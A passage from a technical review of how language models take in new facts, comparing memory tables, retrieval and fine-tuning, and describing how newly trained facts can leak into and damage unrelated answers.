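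Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, accept that compressing knowledge into trained parameters makes it impossible to write facts in directly. They leave an existing language model unchanged and add two small networks, trained to imitate the predictions of a nearest-neighbour search like that of kNN-LM. A component called the router decides how much weight π each source m gets at each token:

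p<sub>core</sub>(token) = Σ<sub>m</sub> π<sub>m</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(token)

Facts that may change go into a separate list of questions and answers. The system finds the closest stored question, and a second gate decides whether to trust its answer. If so, that answer gets 80 percent of the weight:

p(token) = 0.2 × p<sub>core</sub>(token) + 0.8 × p<sub>stored</sub>(token)

If not, p<sub>core</sub> alone decides.

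Lu and colleagues wrote 200 facts into the list for each of two models that had got nearly all of them wrong. One model then answered all 200 correctly and the other 199. The test reused the questions they had written in, so it doesn't cover rephrased ones. They also checked 400 answers that had been right before, and one changed. The release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* went from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". This was easy to trace to the system retrieving a fact stored for another question. The results are good evidence that side effects can be rare and traceable with the readable list, but the test didn't cover the two trained networks or Engram's tables.

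When Lu and colleagues instead made the list a fourth source for the router, scores on three sets of questions rose by only 0.8 to 1.2 points, compared with 7.9 to 8.9 points with the separate gate. The router had been trained while the list was empty or nearly empty and had learned to give it little weight, so even correct facts in the list barely improved the scores.

### Shared rows and a single gate

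Hashing makes different phrases share rows, so the row for "Kel by" might also serve a phrase from a cookery book. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *FactorEngram* that the phrases sharing parameters are usually unrelated, and that phrases with similar meanings share none.

Collisions may matter less in practice than one would expect. In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) gave separate rows to the 100,000 most frequent two-token phrases and the 100,000 most frequent three-token phrases. These covered about 55 percent of the two-token lookups and 23 percent of the three-token ones. With the same total number of parameters, the loss was 4.480 with the separate rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Lin suggests that sharing rows may even help by keeping the model from fitting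 individual phrases too closely. The experiment was small, with a main network of 185 million parameters trained on about 82 million tokens. The average loss over all tokens could also hide serious damage from collisions to a few rare names.

Lin considers the gate a bigger problem. In one trained model, the average loss was 5.28 at positions where the gate was most open and 3.90 where it was between 0.2 and 0.4. Lin attributes this to the gate learning early on to favour frequent phrases, which were then easier to predict, and continuing to favour them after rarer phrases became easier. But the loss might also be higher because the gate opens widest where the next token is hard to predict and the table can help most. Comparing the loss at the same positions with and without the table would help distinguish between these explanations.

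Yang and colleagues point out another weakness of the gate. It can strengthen or weaken the whole row for "the bank", but it can't select the riverside meaning and leave out the financial one. Their alternative builds each phrase's vector from a shared set of components and gives every component its own gate. On the hardest version of a test of finding information in long texts, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 25.7 percent without a table, 16.6 percent with their reproduction of Engram, and 44.2 percent with the new design. But Cheng and colleagues had found that Engram improved retrieval from long texts at 27 billion parameters, raising the score on one task from 84.2 to 97.0 percent. The models differ in size, structure and the position of the tables, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

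### When added memory hurts

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, studied the harm directly by adding Engram tables to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and training them on biology and chemistry problems. They then grouped the test questions by how the model had done without the table: whether its final answer was wrong, whether its reasoning contained a faulty step, and whether its answers varied between attempts.

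Turning on the table raised scores by 4.71 points on chemistry questions where the reasoning had been faulty. It lowered scores by up to 4.45 points in the chemistry groups based on varying answers, although the corresponding biology groups gained about 2 points. The best layer for the table also depended on the task, and scores for ordering the steps of an experiment were best with no table.

In the most striking failure, combining two changes to Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures from 60 percent to 39 percent. One change was ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, and the other was adding an embedding table. Neither changed the score on its own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

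Bi and colleagues could predict some of the harm using rules that decide from the question alone whether to switch the table on. In the three tasks where they show the comparison, the rules did better than switching it on at random for the same share of questions. However, they chose two of those tasks because the rules helped most there, and had to tune the rules separately for each task and model. The harm may also be smaller in models trained with their tables from the start, like DeepSeek's, because the layers can adapt to the table.

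### How far a changed row can reach

A table addresses the worry about unpredictability mainly by letting a developer work out in advance where each row will be used. Almost every prompt uses the weights in the layers, but a row matters only when the text contains a phrase that hashes to it. If the training text contains a billion different three-token phrases and the table has 16 million rows, about 60 phrases share each row. Changing all eight rows for "of Kel by" would therefore affect about 500 other phrases, most of them through only one of their eight rows. The developer could list these phrases and test prompts that contain them.

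This protection disappears if the developer continues training the whole model on articles about Dunn, because the layers change too. To keep it, the developer would have to freeze the layers and train only the rows for Kelby. Even then, they could tell from the list where the change enters the model, but not what the gate and the later layers do with it. A direct test would compare answers to unrelated questions before and after such an update, then repeat the comparison with the same fact trained into the layers. The average losses and benchmark scores from the Engram experiments can't replace this test, because a model can improve on average while some of its answers to unrelated questions get worse.

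## Which route gives more correct answers

Most accuracy tests compare training a model on a set of documents with letting the same model retrieve passages from them. Retrieval was much more accurate in the early tests. Better training methods have since closed much of the gap, and which route is more accurate now depends on how developers write the training text and how often the search finds the right passage.

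### Early tests

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested three models on 910 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023. The models' training text ended before these events. To test retrieval, they used an embedding search to add up to five passages to the prompt. To test training, they continued pretraining the models on the passages, either in the original wording or with ten paraphrases of each. The scores are in percent.

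| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on originals | Trained with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Training on paraphrases helped, as Allen-Zhu and Li's work on wording suggests it would, but retrieval alone was still 19 to 31 points ahead. All three models did worse with training and retrieval together than with retrieval alone, so this kind of training seems to have made them worse at using passages. The test favored retrieval, because every question came from a passage in the datastore and probably shared some of its words. But retrieval also beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons on existing exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, though by smaller margins.

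*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a system that uses retrieval only when the subject of a question is obscure enough, with a different threshold for each type of question. With GPT-3, this system scored 46.5 percent on PopQA, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters needed retrieval for almost every question, while larger ones could often answer questions about well-known subjects from their weights. On a second set of questions, mostly about less popular subjects, all the models used retrieval much more often.

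### Rewriting documents before training on them

Paraphrasing a passage ten times only rewords the same sentences. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried a more thorough kind of rewriting, called EntiGraph, on 265 articles and short books. They asked GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each document, then write about how pairs and trios of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new text, mixed with some general text.

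When the model answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the original documents had lowered its accuracy. Training on simple rephrasings raised it only slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped rephrasing after 38 million tokens.

Retrieval still did slightly better than training. The untrained model scored 60.4 percent with retrieved passages, so training gave 80 percent of the gain that retrieval did. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6 percent, which suggests that varied training text avoids the harm Ovadia and colleagues saw. The search found the right article in its top eight passages for 99.6 percent of questions, so most of the remaining errors must come from missing the relevant part of the article or misreading it. GPT-4 scored 86.1 percent with the whole article in its prompt.

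It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model, in which entities are points and each relation stated in the documents is a link between two of them. Their imagined learner memorises only the links it reads. If one sentence makes Marta Dunn mayor of Kelby and another puts Kelby on the river Arl, the learner has two links but no link from Dunn to the Arl. At each step, the rewriter picks two entities at random, looks for a chain of links between them and writes out the connections along it. After t steps, the share of pairs that the learner knows is roughly

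p + C × (1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> μ<sub>k</sub>(1 − a<sub>k</sub>)<sup>t</sup>)

where p is the share of pairs linked in the original documents and C depends on how many pairs a chain can connect. The formula sorts these pairs into groups. Group k contains a fraction μ<sub>k</sub> of them, and each step has a chance a<sub>k</sub> of filling in any one. The easy pairs fill in first, so the curve rises in a straight line, then with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off. It fits the measured accuracy well up to 455 million tokens. It also has a ceiling at p + C, because rewriting can only spell out what already follows from the documents.

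### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same method for every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) instead asked a model to suggest ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to something familiar. The model then carried out each suggestion separately, and the results became training text.

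They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each kind of rewriting. SimpleWikiQA consists of the 3,449 questions with a Wikipedia source in SimpleQA, a collection of obscure trivia. FinanceBench contains questions about companies' financial filings.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA (%) | FinanceBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
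| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On trivia, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained one did with the document in front of it. On the financial questions it was far behind, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to questions that require reasoning as well as recall. But even on questions that mainly involve finding a figure, the best score from training was 66.2 percent, compared with 84.7 percent with the document.

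Variety in the training text seems to matter more than how many of the test answers it contains. The generated questions and answers contained the answers to slightly more test questions than the Active Reading text did, but the model learned less from them. The Active Reading versions of a document shared much less wording with one another. Training on text from a larger model didn't help. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 percent after training on its own text and 62.3 percent after training on a 70-billion-parameter model's text.

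These results come from a small library, about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by making each training step change the weights much more and by mixing in far more ordinary pretraining text. They don't know why the ordinary text helps the model learn new facts.

They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia. They generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles, added a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times. The model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA, up from 7.3. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1 percent and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion scored 24.9, both from memory. WikiExpert's score is strong for an 8-billion-parameter model, but far below the 66 percent it could reach after training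 on only the relevant articles. The full SimpleQA includes questions without a Wikipedia source, but these are a minority and can't explain most of the drop.

### Documents the model has never seen

When a test is based on Wikipedia, it's not entirely clear whether training added a fact or only made an old one easier to recall. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, used material that Qwen3-8B mostly didn't know, including fictional patient records, company earnings reports and technical support notes. They generated questions about each document and trained the model to imitate the answers it gave when the document was in its prompt.

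The average score over five tests was 24.9 percent without any document and 73.6 percent with the right document in the prompt. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, scored 64.5 percent. Training all the weights scored 59.8 percent, partly because the model became worse at giving answers in the required format. The gap between LoRA and the prompt depended heavily on the task. On technical support questions, LoRA nearly matched the prompt, with 74.3 percent against 74.7. On earnings reports, where the model has to pick exact numbers from tables and put them into a formula, LoRA scored 49.0 percent against 66.8.

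In that comparison, each document had its own set of added weights, and the model always received the right set. A real system has to search for the right document and may use several. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried averaging the added weights of the documents that a search returned. Going from one document to three lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 23.5 percent on technical support questions and from 34.5 to 4.9 percent on earnings reports. Training one set of weights on all the documents gave 40.0 percent on the support questions and 13.0 percent on the earnings reports. Facts from several documents are therefore much easier to combine in a prompt than by merging weights.

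They also tested a method between the two, called a cartridge. Attention computes two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is what the token contributes. A cartridge is a trained set of keys and values that replaces a document and can take up far less space. With the right document, cartridges averaged 70.6 percent. They also worked well together, scoring 83.2 percent on patient records with ten retrieved documents, and matched ordinary retrieval across the tests. This suggests that a document can be useful without being kept as text, as long as it stays separate from the others.

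### How much retrieval helps as models grow

A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose how much text to use for pretraining and how much to put in the datastore. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* studied this choice with models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The datastores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages. Some contained only text the model hadn't seen, while others repeated its training text. A search added five passages to each question.

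The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

L = A n<sup>−α</sup> + B d<sup>−β</sup> + L<sub>0</sub> − C n<sup>−δ</sup> (s/10)<sup>−ζ</sup> log(1 + ηr)

Here L is the perplexity of the correct answer, measured per character, so lower is better. The number of parameters is n, the number of pretraining tokens is d and the number of tokens in the datastore is r, all in billions. The ratio d/n, written s, is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each test. The first three terms describe a model without retrieval, and the last term is the amount by which retrieval lowers L.

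For Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, C is 0.0132, δ is 0.604, ζ is 0.258 and η is a million. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens of training and a datastore of 1 billion tokens, retrieval lowers perplexity by 0.0132 × log(1,000,001), or 0.18. A model with 3 billion parameters, the same training per parameter and the same datastore gains 3<sup>−0.604</sup> = 0.52 times as much, or 0.09. Training the smaller model on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion also reduces its gain, to 10<sup>−0.258</sup> = 0.55 times the original, or 0.10. Smaller and less-trained models gain more from retrieval in seven of the nine tests.

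Adding a datastore helps much more than enlarging it. Across the measured combinations, a datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91 percent of the largest gain, even though the largest datastores had 20 tokens per parameter. This doesn't show that a small datastore is enough for rare facts. The researchers read some of the retrieved passages, which were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. A passage about local elections may make "Dunn" a little more likely, but only a page about Kelby can confirm who won.

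Retrieval also helped when the datastore only repeated the training text. The three largest models gained 72 to 92 percent as much from this text as from unseen text. So most of the benefit in these tests came from giving the model text it had already been trained on. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store facts they can't recall, although the passages may also have supplied details the models hadn't stored.

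The researchers also calculated how many tokens of extra pretraining would have the same effect as one token in the datastore. For Natural Questions, it was 0.23 when the model had trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. As training continues, retrieval and further training both help less, but the benefit of further training shrinks faster.

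### Why accuracy shows the opposite pattern

When *To Memorize or to Retrieve* measured accuracy instead of perplexity, larger and better-trained models gained more from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests to which it could fit a formula. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the fitted formulas imply that ten times as much training per parameter reduces the perplexity gain from retrieval by about a fifth but triples the accuracy gain.

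Perplexity and accuracy can disagree because perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the others. Suppose the right answer is "Dunn", and a small model gives it a probability of 0.001 and gives "Hollis" 0.02. A retrieved passage raises these to 0.01 and 0.03. The perplexity of the right answer falls from 1,000 to 100, but the model still answers "Hollis". In a larger model, the passage might raise "Dunn" from 0.20 to 0.28 and lower "Hollis" from 0.25 to 0.22. Perplexity then falls only from 5 to 3.6, but the model's answer changes from wrong to right.

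To check this, the researchers used a third measure, which compares the probabilities of the options regardless of which is highest. It usually agreed with accuracy, so the reversal appears as soon as the other options are taken into account. The likely reason is that larger models are better at using a passage to tell the options apart, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. The experiment's results also don't extend to open questions about rare facts, because accuracy on Natural Questions and SimpleQA hardly changed in these small models, leaving no reliable pattern to fit.

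In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters. Each model could search the collections it had trained on, and a reranker ordered the results. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The last column gives an estimate of how many times more training compute the model would have needed to reach the same score without retrieval.

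| Parameters | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

The average is 4.9 times, though the last estimate depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the largest model Fang and colleagues trained. Test questions leaked into the training data can't explain the gain, because it barely changed when they removed documents that shared long strings of text with MMLU.

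Here the gain in accuracy falls with model size, from 11.9 points to 5.5, whereas it rose with size in the models of up to 3 billion parameters. Both results could hold if very small models can't use passages well and very large ones already know many of the answers. But the two studies used different tests and search systems, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Obscure trivia with and without search

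The benefit of retrieval is much larger on SimpleQA. Fang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5 percent of the questions from memory and 74.0 percent with retrieval. The 74.0 percent score is three times that of WikiExpert, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens to learn Wikipedia, and is also higher than the 65.9 percent that Lin and colleagues got by giving the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B the right document. Lin and colleagues' figure therefore seems to underestimate what a small model can do with a document, and training and prompting may have tied on trivia because the plain model was poor at using documents.

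All of these models are versions of Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. Search probably helps less on such questions for newer models such as GPT-5, which have more facts in their weights but still can't recall all of them.

Much of Llama 3.1 8B's remaining error came from how the datastore was prepared. The model scored 55.4 percent on SimpleQA with a popular ready-made copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, 59.1 percent with another from June 2025, and 69.0 percent with a copy that Fang and colleagues made from June 2025 pages. The ready-made copies often left out bullet points, tables and the summary boxes beside articles, where many short facts appear. Adding the non-Wikipedia pages that the question writers had cited raised the score to 85.2 percent. Adding large amounts of irrelevant web text lowered accuracy only slightly.

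### When the search misses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *In-Cell Learning* how quickly one route can overtake the other in accuracy. They chose 2,000 PopQA facts about subjects with fewer than 300 Wikipedia views a month and wrote three short sentences for each fact. Their method trains compressed models, in which every weight is rounded to one of a few values. It moves each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so rounding again gives back the original model.

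The retrieval tests used two datastores, each with 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors. One stored the sentences about the facts separately. The other had each sentence in the middle of one of the paragraphs, to imitate a collection of chunked documents. Each search returned five results, and the scores are in percent.

| Method | 1.7B model, separate sentences | 1.7B model, chunks | 4B model, separate sentences | 4B model, chunks |
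|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Keyword search | 97.7 | 73.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 |
| Embedding search | 98.7 | 40.5 | 98.9 | 41.6 |
| Facts in the weights | 81.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Facts in the weights and keyword search | 97.2 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 92.1 |
| Right passage supplied | 98.4 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

Retrieval from separate sentences was nearly perfect and beat training, but training beat retrieval from chunks. The bottom row shows that the models could read the chunks well, so the problem was the search. Keyword search found the answer for 80 percent of questions and embedding search for 49 percent.

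The chunks were harder to search than most real ones because the paragraph surrounding each fact was unrelated to it. In an actual article, the text around Marta Dunn's name would probably be about Kelby or its council, which would help the search. Training was also easier, since it used the clean sentences in both cases. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when search fails, but developers can't use it to estimate how often their own search will fail.

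Search is also weak on questions that combine two facts, because it has to find both. On a separate set of such questions, keyword search returning three sentences gave 68 percent correct answers. When the facts were also in the weights, a single retrieved sentence was enough for 96 percent, because the weights already held the other fact.

### What decided each result

The studies disagree less than their headline scores suggest, because they gave the two routes different advantages.

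| Study | Which did better | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Retrieval | Training text had little variety, and questions came from the stored passages |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval, by a little | Search almost never missed, but the model often failed to use what it found |
| Lin and colleagues | A tie on trivia, the prompt on finance | Varied training text, a small library and a weak reader |
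| Rakotonirina and colleagues | The prompt | Exact figures, and the difficulty of merging weights from several documents |
| *To Memorize or to Retrieve* | Retrieval over no retrieval | Model size, amount of training and the choice of measure |
| Fang and colleagues | Retrieval over no retrieval | Model size on exams, and the quality of the datastore on trivia |
| Liu and colleagues | Retrieval with separate sentences, training with chunks | Whether the search found the fact |

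Training clearly beat retrieval only where the search often missed the right passage. It is therefore useful to measure how often that passage reaches the prompt before deciding to train. If it nearly always does, training the same facts into the weights can add only a few points. If it often doesn't, the developer can repair the search or train the facts in as a backup, but the training has to be done well. Poorly trained facts made Ovadia and colleagues' retrieval system worse, while well-trained ones raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score with retrieved chunks from 74.9 to 92.1 percent.

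## How newly trained facts leak into unrelated answers

The accuracy tests mostly measured whether a model had learned the new facts. A developer who trains the Kelby election into the weights also needs to know whether the model will still answer other questions correctly. Experiments since 2024 show that training on new facts often damages unrelated answers, but that a developer can predict some of the damage and prevent much of it.

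### Training on one odd text at a time

Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, a collection they call Outlandish. Each text contains one of twelve key words: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each key word range from plain facts through fantastical stories to scrambled words. One makes absurd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

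They ran a separate experiment for each text. The text took one of the eight places in each batch of training examples for 20 to 40 steps in a row, and ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles filled the other seven. They then gave the model openings on the same theme as the key word, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a priming score:

S<sub>prime</sub> = average over openings X of [ P<sub>after</sub>(key word | X) / P<sub>before</sub>(key word | X) ]

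Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00001 to 0.01 after the opening about sand, and from 0.0001 to 0.02 after one about polluted water. The ratios are 1,000 and 200, so the score is their average, 600. A similar ratio, taken after the text's own opening, measures how well the model has memorised the text.

After training on the text about joy, the model used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. It wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The new word displaced answers that the model had previously given with high confidence. The leak mostly affected prompts about color, and the word's probability rose much less after openings about countries or jobs.

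A ratio can exaggerate the problem, because a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, though hardly any user would see it. Sun and colleagues therefore also let the model write freely and counted how often the key word appeared. The count rose along with the score, so the leak reaches the model's answers.

### Predicting the leak from the old model

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements that can be taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model, before training, gave to the key word at its place in the text. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and training on a text three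 times, 20 steps apart, was enough to produce it.

The pattern also appears among the 110 texts that share a key word. For these texts, the priming score uses the same probabilities from before training, and only the text around the key word differs. The pattern among them therefore can't be an artefact of rare words starting with low probabilities and having more room to rise.

In the Kelby example, a developer could run the election report through the old model and look at the probability of "Dunn" where the name first appears. If it is one in 100,000, the developer should expect the name to leak and could check answers about the mayors of other towns. However, the old model usually gives a low probability to facts worth adding, so the threshold will flag a large share of them. The developer can use the probability to predict roughly how much a word will spread and on what theme, but not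 which particular answers will go wrong.

### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, making the key word less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, rewriting each so that related words lead up to the key word. A claim that ripe bananas are vermilion, for example, became a longer sentence that mentions a bright red-orange colour before naming it as vermilion. The median priming score fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original claims. Some of the drop could be chance, because the texts were chosen for their high priming scores, but simply rewording the same texts reduced priming less.

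Sun and colleagues' other remedy was to undo the largest 8 percent of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96 percent, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. This is surprising because engineers who trim an update normally keep the largest changes and discard the rest. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15 percent, the model still remembered the text, but the priming also remained.

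The paper doesn't explain why either remedy works. One idea is that memorising a surprising text takes a bigger change to the model, which then affects unrelated answers. In PaLM 2, memorisation and priming rose together over the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma they didn't.

### Facts that a model used to know

Priming tracks a single word, while other experiments count the questions a model used to get right but now gets wrong, which researchers in this area call hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They asked PaLM 2 each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown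 facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it picked up the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the unknown facts did no harm, mainly because the model had learned few of them. The damage came with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues summarised it as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Accuracy is in percent. In the extreme case, with only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on facts that the model had known well dropped from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. Training on well-known facts for just as long left it at 98.4 percent.

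The harm also spread to unrelated subjects, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at answering who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in what it knew. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", extended training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

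It is hard to be sure which real facts a model has seen in pretraining. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the details of 2,000 of these people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In four further versions, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute were instead about the 1,000 people left out of the first stage. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on people it had learned about and on real facts from Wikidata.

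| Attribute with unfamiliar people | Birth year | Death year | Field of study | University | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Field of study | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the attribute itself fell by half or more, while accuracy on the other three attributes barely fell. Accuracy on real facts, already low, fell by 10 to 28 percent of its original value. The training data still contained familiar people for the other three attributes, which probably protected them, but nothing comparable protected the real facts.

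The mix of familiar and unfamiliar people within an attribute also mattered. Accuracy declined slowly at first when Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the familiar people with strangers, but it fell severely when they removed all the familiar people, even with a small number of strangers. A few facts of an entirely unfamiliar kind can therefore be riskier than a larger number of unfamiliar facts mixed with ones the model knows.

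### Why new facts disturb old ones

Training can damage an old answer only because old and new facts use the same weights. But sharing weights isn't enough to cause damage, according to one experiment. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented places and the countries they are in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million of the name-like places, its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 points, while with random identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points.

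This suggests that the cause is overlap, meaning that a new fact disturbs old facts whose subjects have similar hidden states. It counts against two other explanations. If the model were running out of capacity, a million facts should do similar damage whatever the places are called. If it were learning to answer without any basis, it should learn that just as well from the random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues tested the overlap explanation further by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with random characters, using 10,000 places each time. Before any fine-tuning, they measured similarity to real cities on a scale where 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction.

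| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which the hidden state k of a subject acts as a key, and each answer y has a direction u<sub>y</sub> that raises its score. One training step on a new subject with answer a changes the score of y for an old subject by

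η × ⟨u<sub>y</sub>, u<sub>a</sub> − ū⟩ × ⟨k<sub>new</sub>, k<sub>old</sub>⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer direction weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose learning about one new Greek town would raise the score of "Greece" by 1 for a subject with the same key. If Milan's overlap with the new towns is 0.7 and "Italy" leads "Greece" by 2 points for Milan, three new towns add 2.1 to the score of "Greece" and the model starts to place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take 21 towns to cause the same error.

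In the full theory, the damage depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap. With the measured similarities, that product is about 40 times as large for a million random identifiers as for 10,000 name-like places, yet the random identifiers did less damage. Part of the measured similarity may be common to all names and harmless. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the theory can be used to rank sets of facts by risk. Still, a developer can measure the overlap before training, which makes it another possible warning sign alongside the probability of the key word.

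Dang and colleagues propose that training on new facts draws attention away from the subject of the question. In their models, as the share of unfamiliar people grew, attention from the start of the answer to the person's name fell, and so did accuracy. To test whether the lost attention was a cause of the errors, they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. Errors became much less frequent, both for the affected attribute and for real facts. But on the real facts, attention to the names dropped even further than without the penalty. The penalty might have helped by limiting how much the model changed overall, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented places.

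Another explanation is that a model has no single, consistent picture of the world. The model in the Manhattan experiment gave nearly perfect directions without a consistent map of the streets. If much of a model's knowledge consists of rules tied to particular wordings, training in a new fact could change the answer to any question with similar wording, even an unrelated one.

Dang and colleagues found evidence that fits this. They trained models on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether a birth year is odd, then tested variants of the questions on familiar people. Performance dropped by 16.6 percent when the wording was similar but the meaning differed, as when "odd" became "even", and by only 6.7 percent when the wording differed but the meaning was the same. A model that understood the questions should show the opposite pattern. The invented places fit too, because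 their names share pieces of spelling with real cities and resemble them in the model's hidden states.

None of these studies tested the patchwork explanation by making a model's picture of the world more coherent and then measuring the leakage. Sun and colleagues came closest. They added the logical consequences of each odd claim to the training text, in case priming came from the model's failure to work them out. This reduced priming less than having the text lead up to the key word did.

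### Updates that do little damage

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for ways to add facts safely. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points. Training it only on facts it already knew caused no such drop.

They reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

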